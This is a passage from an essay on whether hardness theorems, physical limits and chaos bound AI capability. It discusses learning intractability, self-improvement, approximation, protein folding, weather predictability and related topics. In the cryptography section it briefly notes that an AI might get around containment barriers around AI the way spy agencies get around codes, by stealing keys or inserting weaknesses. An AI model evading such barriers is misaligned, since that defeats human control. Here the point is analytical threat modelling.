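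This requirement applies to both people and machines, and it is not very restrictive in practice, since a one-gigabyte program can have a complexity of up to eight billion bits. If anything, the theorem is a reason not to expect a short master algorithm, which isn't needed to outperform human experts.

Another result from Legg makes the limit look even less important. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore be extremely slow to compute, and a real-world process is unlikely to generate one. But the short predictor is far too slow to use. Before guessing the 51st digit, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. This would take 160,000 years on a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a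 second.

There is also a limit on what anyone can prove about predictors. Under any consistent set of mathematical axioms, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to a given complexity, once that complexity exceeds some threshold. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms. Powerful predictors exist above it, but people would have to find them by experiment and could never fully verify them. Ganguly's argument about prediction horizons is similar, but he only sketches a proof. His claim also covers all chaotic environments at once, so an agent might still work out how far ahead it can predict one particular system.

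### Learning to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) pose a more direct challenge in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. If they are right, any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human-like only in undemanding tests.

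The argument assumes very generous conditions for an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. She has to find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, chance is 1%, and she needs only a little more than that. Her method may sometimes fail. Its probability of success and the program's margin over chance need only be "non-negligible", meaning that they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.

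The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. One of two things is true: either an efficient program within the size limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit is right with probability above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)),

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and δ = 1/2, the bound is about 50.1%. The task is to say which case holds. It sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable.

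Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her standard. She could feed it the labelled strings, test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat enough times to rule out bad luck. At least one attempt should beat chance by a clear margin if a perfect program exists, and no attempt can if none exists. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

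*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the weak step in the proof. The original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but its proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The contradiction arises only if Dr Ingenia's method also works on Hirahara's labelled strings. A method for learning human behaviour need not work on them, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure that arbitrary data lack. For example, when people play chess, their moves follow the rules.

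He supports this by pointing out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people. If one replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the same proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above a threshold.

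Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some respects but may have made it much harder by asking her to cope with every distribution, so a bound on her task does not establish a bound on the real one. He compares this with calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables per clause, and fast algorithms exist for all such formulas.

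They also accept that some program generates human behaviour, which raises a further difficulty. A "learning method" that ignored all data and printed that program would succeed at once. Engineers can't use this method, because nobody knows the program. But its existence means that intractability in this sense must be a property of a whole family of distributions that a single method has to handle, not of one fixed distribution that a short, fast program generates.

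To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that the definition allows a hard family. One suggestion is that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, failure is inevitable but uninteresting. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. Much of the success of image-recognition networks, for example, comes from biases that suit photographs.

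The proof therefore shows that learning arbitrary distributions is intractable, given the standard conjecture that fast algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems even with random numbers. That result applies to human learners too, and it adds little to what researchers have known since the 1980s. The proof does not show that human-like AI is intractable. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved human behaviour is tractable to learn, so it could still turn out to be intractable.

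In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy goes further and questions whether such arguments should assume that P and NP differ. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This argument is less convincing than his original reply. Intractability describes how the required computation grows with problem size, so it does not imply that a single success at a fixed size is extremely unlikely, and evolution ran for billions of years across vast numbers of organisms.

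Even a sound version of the theorem would not settle whether machines can outperform people, because it is about imitating them. AlphaZero surpassed people without studying any human games. A system that ran a company for ten years would likewise need better results than its rivals, and it could get them without behaving like a human executive.

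## Check whether the theorem applies to the problem at hand

A hardness theorem limits a machine only if the machine has to solve the problem the theorem describes. Most such theorems concern methods that must handle every possible case, often exactly. Several writers have used these theorems to argue that AI's prospects are modest, and their argument depends on how often real tasks impose those requirements.

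### From hardness to weak AI

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam makes an influential version of this argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He doubts that a machine could rapidly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. His main example is chemistry, where the exact equations are still impractical to solve for more than a few electrons, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the number of particles.

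Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is equally hard. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would never add up to more than a doubling. These figures follow from a simple rule. If the team's intelligence is 1, and designing a mind of intelligence x takes effort proportional to x², then

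next generation = 2 × √(current generation).

Starting from 2, this gives 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, leveling off at four times the intelligence of the whole team. Naam is arguing against a sudden runaway, and his numbers allow a very superhuman machine.

The rule also assumes fixed resources. If each generation had twice the computing power of the one before, the sequence would be 2, 4, 8, 16, with no levelling off, although the extra computers would cost money. Nobody knows whether the effort grows with the square of intelligence or in some other way. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a friendly rebuttal, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a series of poorly known probabilities.

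Walsh argues more generally that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually work. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligence does not need to solve those problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He also notes that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... But that series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so the example gives little support to predictions of rapid growth.

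Adams uses the argument to make a case for safety. Cryptographers protect messages by making attackers solve a hard problem, and he suggests building barriers around AI in the same way. Even if nobody builds them, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain AI systems. His complaint that intelligence has no technical definition also weakens Naam's argument, because a hardness theorem needs an exactly defined problem and nobody has defined "designing a mind of intelligence x".

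*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the reasoning behind such arguments as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve problems in these classes only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
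5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that no single AI will change much. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, then all AI systems together won't change much either. According to the essay, the conclusion follows from the premises, but every premise is questionable or false. One false premise would defeat the argument, though that would not show that AI will be powerful.

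### Ways round worst-case hardness

Adams gives three examples of NP-complete problems: the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. People routinely solve large cases of all three. For the packing problem, a method that Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published in 1975 can always find, in polynomial time, a selection within 1% of the best possible value.

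**Typical cases.** A planner can translate a planning problem into a logical formula, with one variable for each fact and each action at each step, and clauses that state the rules. Any setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is a plan. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for such a planner. One satellite problem had 989,250 possible actions and became a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of possible settings has about six million digits. The planner found a 20-step plan in 14.5 seconds, excluding translation, and never had to undo a choice.

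Such formulas are easy because of their structure, and the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable are so hard that several hundred variables can be enough to defeat programs that must give a definite answer.

Some very large routing problems have also been solved exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes one that arose in chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. A program found the shortest in 2005–06, using about 136 years of processor time according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) certifies the result. The University of Waterloo also reports that in 2025 researchers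 proved a 178-day walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea to be optimal, meaning that no other order of stops would shorten the estimated time by even one second.

Larger maps do not always take longer to solve. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives 250 years of processor time for a 2018 tour of 49,687 British pubs, but 97 years for a 2021 tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments. Better methods and differences between the maps could both have contributed to the drop.

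**Approximation.** The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists records for the shortest known tour of 1.9 million cities. The best tour in June 2003 was already within 0.083% of a lower bound that researchers established in 2007. By October 2025 the record was within 0.047% of that bound. The latest improvement came more than four years after the previous record and saved 44 metres on a tour of 7.5 million kilometres. The last fraction of a percent is extremely hard to gain but would make almost no difference to a delivery company.

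How close to the cheapest tour a fast algorithm can guarantee to get depends on the exact problem. If travel costs are the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct trip, a fast algorithm from the 1970s guarantees a tour that costs at most 50% more than the cheapest. Air fares can break the second condition, because a direct flight may cost more than two connecting ones. If costs can be arbitrary and the traveller must visit each city exactly once, then unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tour that costs at most 1,000 times as much as the cheapest.

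A toy planning problem called Blocks World shows why a good plan can be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. A robot must rearrange stacks of blocks on a large table, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its destination, because each is in the other's way. The shortest plan puts A on the table, moves C onto B and then moves A onto D, which takes three moves.

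With many blocks, such deadlocks overlap, and setting one block aside may resolve several of them. Finding the shortest plan means choosing the fewest blocks to set aside, which Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 is NP-hard. But a planner can always reach the goal by putting every misplaced block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the simple plan is at most twice as long as the shortest. Whether saving up to half the moves matters depends on the time and resources each move takes.

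**Special structure.** The time exact inference takes in a Bayesian network depends less on the number of facts than on how tangled their connections are, which treewidth measures. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of facts that the calculation must consider together when it combines facts in the best order. With n yes-or-no facts and treewidth w, standard methods take roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps.

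Suppose each of 1,000 facts depends only on the one before it, like a rumour passing down a line of people. The treewidth is then 1, and the program only has to carry forward the probability that the latest person has heard the rumour, which takes about 4,000 steps in total. Listing every possible state would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. If the same facts had a treewidth of 20, the calculation would take about two billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. With a treewidth of 100, it would take 80 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

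Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved in 2010 that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, there is no efficient general method for exact inference in networks with high treewidth. The recent claims against that hypothesis weaken the support for this conclusion, although exact inference would remain NP-hard. Nobody has measured the treewidth of a ten-year business strategy, so a sceptic who relies on the hardness of inference would need to show that the strategy requires exact answers about a large group of interdependent facts.

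**Changing the problem.** *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way. The owner can put barcodes on the floor instead of improving the robot's vision. The delivery company with 20 vans and 1,000 stops has a similar option. If its customers agree to collect parcels from 40 lockers, each van visits only two, and the company no longer has to optimise the order of stops. It still has to decide which van serves which lockers, but that is a much smaller problem.

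Tolerating a small risk of error can help too. One standard randomized test for whether a number is prime misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 20 independent runs reduce the risk of missing it to less than one in a trillion. But most complexity theorists suspect that random choices alone never turn an exponential problem into a polynomial one.

### What hardness predicted about protein folding

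A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the 1990s, several groups proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, including one in which the chain lies on a grid. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that had stayed hard despite decades of growth in computing power, which was a fair description in 2014.

In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes that the organisers had kept secret, with a typical error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for over 200 million proteins, and two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

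AlphaFold 2 is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a fast method that finds the lowest-energy shape for every possible chain in the simplified models, unless P equals NP. Natural proteins are a small and unusual subset of possible chains. Most have to fold reliably within seconds or minutes to be useful to a cell, so evolution has tended to select chains that fold easily. AlphaFold 2 also predicts shapes without calculating which has the lowest energy. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined, and it uses related proteins in other species, whose differences give clues about which parts of the chain touch. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

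Hardness theory therefore correctly implied that faster computers would not make exact calculation feasible, but it did not show whether natural proteins had patterns a program could learn. The example is only somewhat encouraging for business strategy, because nobody has 100,000 ten-year strategies with known best answers.

### Where hardness does bind

Dismissing complexity theory altogether goes to the opposite extreme, because the field includes theorems about approximation and the hardness of typical cases, which cryptographers rely on. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, leaves these out when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the bounds of AI or human capabilities. Its reason is that the field's results mainly concern deterministic and fully general solutions to problems of growing size.

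MAX-3SAT is a clear example of a limit on approximation. It asks for a setting of the variables that satisfies as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. If every clause has three different variables, each clause fails for only one of the eight ways to set them, so tossing a coin for each variable satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

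His proof translates any NP problem into a formula. If the answer to the problem is "yes", some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, and if it is "no", no setting satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of them. A fast algorithm that always satisfied 88% of the clauses whenever all of them could be satisfied would show which kind of formula it had been given, and so solve the original problem. In the worst case, then, no fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying many more clauses than setting the variables by coin toss would, though it can do far better on typical formulas.

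Approximation does not always make Bayesian reasoning tractable either. Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and respond to the objection that the calculations are intractable by saying that the brain only approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximating these calculations is often intractable too. The paper accepts that brains may use approximate methods, but calling the methods approximate does not explain why they are fast. The explanation has to come from restrictions on the problems that the brain faces, such as low treewidth. Someone who claims that an AI could achieve superhuman inference by approximation, or that human experts already do, also has to identify the restrictions that would make the approximation fast.

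Cryptography is different because its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one, and for a good cipher nobody knows a much faster method. This security depends on unproven assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. A large quantum computer would break several widely used systems, and the US standards agency published replacements in 2024.

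Even an unbreakable code protects only against attacks on the code itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and inserting weaknesses into software. An AI might similarly get around Adams's barriers even if it could not break them. His expectation that nature will constrain AI is also weaker than the comparison with cryptography suggests, because cryptographers deliberately select hard cases, while problems in nature are usually not selected for difficulty.

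In the ten-year contest, the human firm could encrypt its plans, and a superhuman rival would be no better than a human one at breaking a sound cipher by computation. But the rival might still infer much of those plans from job advertisements, purchases and patents.

### What more computing power buys

Suppose the largest problem a computer can solve in a given time has size 100. The table shows what a machine a million times faster can solve in the same time.

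| Work needed for size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 100 | 100 million |
| Proportional to n² | 100 | 100,000 |
| Proportional to n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to 2ⁿ | 100 | about 120 |

The last row supports the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems. But it compares two computers, and the gap between a person and a computer can be much wider. Suppose both have an hour to choose the best combination of yes-or-no decisions by trying every combination. Each added decision doubles the number of combinations for both. A person who checks one combination per second can handle 11 decisions. A computer that checks a billion per second can handle 41, nearly four times as many. A computer a million times faster than that could handle 61.

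Chess gives a similar result. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means examining about 35ᵈ positions. A million-fold increase in speed adds

log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9 plies.

Faster hardware alone adds little depth, but programs can also skip much of this work. Once they find a reply that refutes a move, they don't have to examine the other replies to it. If they always consider the best moves first, the number of positions falls to roughly 35^(d/2), and the same increase in speed adds about 7.8 plies.

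The search calculation measures how much deeper a program can look, but not how well it judges the positions it finds, and better judgement can matter more than depth. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, winning 28 games and drawing 72, it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. By the formula above, examining 875 times fewer positions reduces search depth by about two plies with full search, or four with ideal pruning. AlphaZero more than made up for this with a neural network that had learned to evaluate positions and choose moves to explore. It ran on specialised hardware and did far more calculation per position, and critics objected to Stockfish's settings, so the match does not show that AlphaZero needed less computing power. But Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own in 2020.

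### What a small advantage is worth

The remaining premises are that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, and that the extra rewards make little difference in the long run. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that small advantages can decide competitions. For example, a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few percent gains a lot by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes. If transport costs are 30% of revenue and profit is 3%, cutting transport costs by 2% raises profit to 3.6% of revenue, an increase of a fifth.

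Repetition also magnifies an advantage, as in the example of 101 rounds of business. By the essay's calculation, a chess program with a 94% chance of beating Magnus Carlsen in one game would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. The calculation treats the program's expected score as its chance of winning and ignores draws, but the general point holds.

In a single ten-year contest, however, chance can outweigh a small advantage. Suppose two equal firms' market values each move by about 30% in a typical year for reasons outside their control, independently of each other. If better planning makes one firm's value grow 1% faster every year, it ends the decade about 10% ahead on average but has only about a 53% chance of finishing with the higher value. For a 90% chance, it would need to grow about 19% faster every year. The premise that small gains don't matter is false for shipping margins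 and chess matches, but it may be close to true for this contest.

The assumption that many small effects have a small total is weaker. If ten thousand copies of an AI system all worked on one search over yes-or-no decisions, they could handle only about 13 more decisions than a single copy. But they could also work on 10,000 different problems. A Go champion needs 15 years or more of training, as the essay points out, while anyone with the hardware can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Human-level systems could therefore have a large total effect through numbers alone.

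### Physical ceilings

Physics sets limits that no algorithm can avoid. Yampolskiy accepts that they exist but suggests they may be too far away to matter in practice. Three standard results make it possible to estimate how far:

- Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
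- Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.
- Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second and store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. It would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees, so it is a bound and not a design.

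John Tromp estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Listing them all at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, a billion times the age of the universe. Erasing just one bit per position would require at least 1.4 × 10²⁴ joules under Landauer's limit, more than 2,000 years of humanity's current energy use. Lloyd's computer could count the positions in under a microsecond, but storing even one bit for each would take more than 20 trillion such computers.

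Present machines are far from these limits. An AI processor weighing about a kilogram performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Lloyd's limit is more than 10³⁵ times higher. The energy limit is closer. An efficient supercomputer uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules per arithmetic operation, billions of times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits, so energy use per operation could fall by perhaps a factor of a million before reaching the limit. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and a computer could in principle avoid most erasures by using reversible steps.

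The limits also apply to brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at body temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much power, so its limit is higher by about the same factor.

Physical limits rule out a solution only when the problem can't be solved without an enormous search. For example, trying every 256-bit key, with one bit erased per key, would take nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

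## Check how far ahead physical systems can be predicted

Chaotic physical systems magnify small differences so quickly that no amount of computing can keep a forecast accurate for long. They can follow laws with no element of chance, but nobody ever knows their starting state perfectly, so the gap between forecast and reality keeps growing. Sceptics cite chaos as a limit on any intelligence. Unlike most proposed limits, this one has a formula, which gives how far ahead a system can be predicted.

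### The prediction horizon

A simple system shows the effect. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.300, the number after eight steps is 0.8. Starting from 0.301, it is 0.056. The initial gap of 0.001 doubles with each step until the two sequences are no longer close.

In many chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially in the same way. If the initial error is ε and λ is the rate of growth, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent, then

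error after time t = ε · e^(λt).

Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches δ. Setting the error equal to δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

In the doubling example, λ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.25, the horizon is ln(250)/0.69, or about eight steps.

Because the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, even much better measurements extend it only modestly. Errors double every ln 2/λ units of time, so measurements a thousand times finer extend the horizon by ln(1,000)/ln 2 ≈ 10 doubling times, and measurements a million times finer extend it by about 20.

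Ten doubling times can still be very long. Errors in the positions of the inner planets take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so knowing the initial positions a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by about 35 million years. The sceptic therefore needs to establish the value of λ as well as show that the system is chaotic.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the system's laws exactly. A flawed model adds new errors at every step, so real forecasts usually fail sooner. A better reasoner can predict further ahead by improving the model and by combining measurements more skilfully to reduce ε, but the forecast horizon still grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

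### Pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table with three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. The ball never slows down, and the player wants it to bounce between the discs for as long as possible. He calculates that each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five.

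This happens because the discs are curved. A ball that arrives off course by a distance x hits a disc of radius R at a point where the surface is tilted by an extra x/R. The tilt turns the ball's new path by 2x/R. After crossing a gap of length L, the ball is off course by about x(1 + 2L/R), which is 5x if the gap is twice the radius.

Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 240 million. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, about the size of a disc. By the same calculation, someone who judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict two bounces, and a machine that measures it to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict six. A machine could therefore predict several times as many bounces as a person, but the extra bounces would take only seconds.

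Heninger adds that measuring the position more finely than an atom would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would make the velocity less certain and the motion would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. By a rough calculation, the quantum limit is a little looser than this, at about 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball that crosses 10-centimetre gaps at a metre per second. But nobody could specify the starting conditions that precisely, because the discs are made of vibrating atoms. The example mostly confirms his point, since precision ten million times finer would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

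The replies mostly accept the calculation but dispute what follows from it. One commenter on the forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control usually means avoiding situations that demand genius. Another, replying to a companion essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, said that intelligence is used to steer events as well as to predict them. Heninger himself notes that professional players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it. So a limit on predicting a system does not necessarily limit control over it.

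*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that chaos limits people as well, so if it prevented effective planning, people could not plan either. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from chaos alone that machines cannot be much better than people. It doesn't refute the narrower claim in AI Impacts' wiki that chaos puts a low ceiling on how well any intelligence can make certain predictions. The wiki also allows that other features of a chaotic system's motion, such as its statistics, may remain predictable.

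### Lorenz's stronger claim

The formula for T has no upper limit, so someone who could keep improving the measurements could extend the horizon indefinitely, though with ever greater effort. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that the horizon for some fluids stays below a finite limit however small the initial error, as long as it isn't zero. In practice, nobody could distinguish such fluids from systems governed by chance.

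He reasoned that a fluid such as the atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, and that small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large, and then for eddies twice as large again. Measuring finer detail adds a step at the start of this chain, but each added step takes less time than the last.

Slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), give a short version of the argument. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and let E(k) be the energy of the flow at that scale. The time an error needs to spread to eddies twice as large is roughly

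τ(k) = k^(−3/2) · E(k)^(−1/2).

If the energy falls off as k^(−p), then τ is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). In a common model of turbulence p is 5/3, so each halving of eddy size multiplies τ by 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the last and largest step takes five days. The whole chain then takes

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

A forecaster who tracked every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would reach 99% of this limit. Tracking all the smaller ones perfectly would add about three hours. If p were 3 instead, every step would take equally long, the sum would grow without bound, and extra precision would keep extending the forecast at the slow rate in the horizon formula.

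Much therefore depends on p, and critics have attacked Lorenz's model on this point. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he used equations for a two-dimensional fluid but emphasised results for an energy spectrum with p = 5/3. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses two-dimensional equations to argue, contrary to Lorenz, that interactions among many eddies can make large-scale motion more predictable.

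The real atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the change from p = 3 to p = 5/3 at about 400 kilometres, with the shallower spectrum at smaller scales. Whether the sum converges depends on the smallest scales, so the scaling argument still implies a finite limit, but it gives no reliable number of days. Lorenz (1975) similarly noted that the general theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays, but not how fast.

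### The two-week estimate for weather

Researchers estimate how fast forecast errors grow by running a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measuring how quickly the two forecasts diverge. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model doubled every five days, which suggested that weather could be predicted about two weeks ahead at most. Zhang, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with two much better models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). One was ECMWF's operational model, with a 9-kilometre grid, and the other was a new American model with a 3-kilometre grid.

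They also arrived at about two weeks. Penn State's *Predictability limit*, a university statement about the research, says daily forecasts for the middle latitudes are reliable up to nine to ten days ahead and new technology could add four or five more. The extra five days would need a nearly perfect model and starting errors of about 10% of their current size, according to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), in which co-authors of the study respond to questions about its methods.

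Selz and Craig describe the physical process behind the limit. Tiny errors grow first in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, where they can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then spread the errors, which grow until they affect weather systems thousands of kilometres across. In their physics-based model, ICON, cutting the starting error to a tenth of today's level steadily extended the forecast horizon. Further cuts helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

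This process does not yet dominate in present forecasts, because their starting errors are large enough to grow directly in the big weather systems. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts. A better forecaster could still predict further ahead, but only by days in the middle latitudes.

The two-week figure also depends on what counts as a useful forecast. Selz and Craig set the limit at the point where the spread among their forecasts reached 25% of its eventual maximum, and a looser tolerance would have given a longer horizon. Other model experiments have given 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. Averages can be predicted even further ahead. A day in Paris next July will very probably be warmer than a day in January, although nobody can forecast the weather on that particular day.

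### What AI weather models have changed

Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of air, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. *GraphCast* (2022) describes an AI model that produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model beat the most accurate operational system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures. Both start from the same sort of information, so part of the traditional system's error came from its model and could be reduced.

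Among later systems, GenCast generates a range of possible forecasts instead of one, to show how uncertain the outcome is. Aurora, published in 2025, has 1.3 billion adjustable parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, and learned from climate simulations and old forecasts as well as past weather. Forecasters now use AI models widely, but more accuracy within the first two weeks does not show that the limit has moved.

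Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They compared GraphCast forecasts for past dates with the weather that followed, then calculated how to change each forecast's starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The changes were about as large as the typical errors in estimates of the current weather.

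For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and always by at least 77%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, which Vonich and Hakim adjusted over 32 days, remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill for 33. The method works only in hindsight because it needs to know the weather that actually followed. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting conditions in advance.

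The adjusted starting conditions may also contain errors that offset GraphCast's own, just as setting a slow clock a few minutes fast in the morning can make it right at noon. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21% and GraphCast's by 62%. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast. Some of the improvement appears to come from more accurate starting conditions, because the average adjustment strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the original data underestimate.

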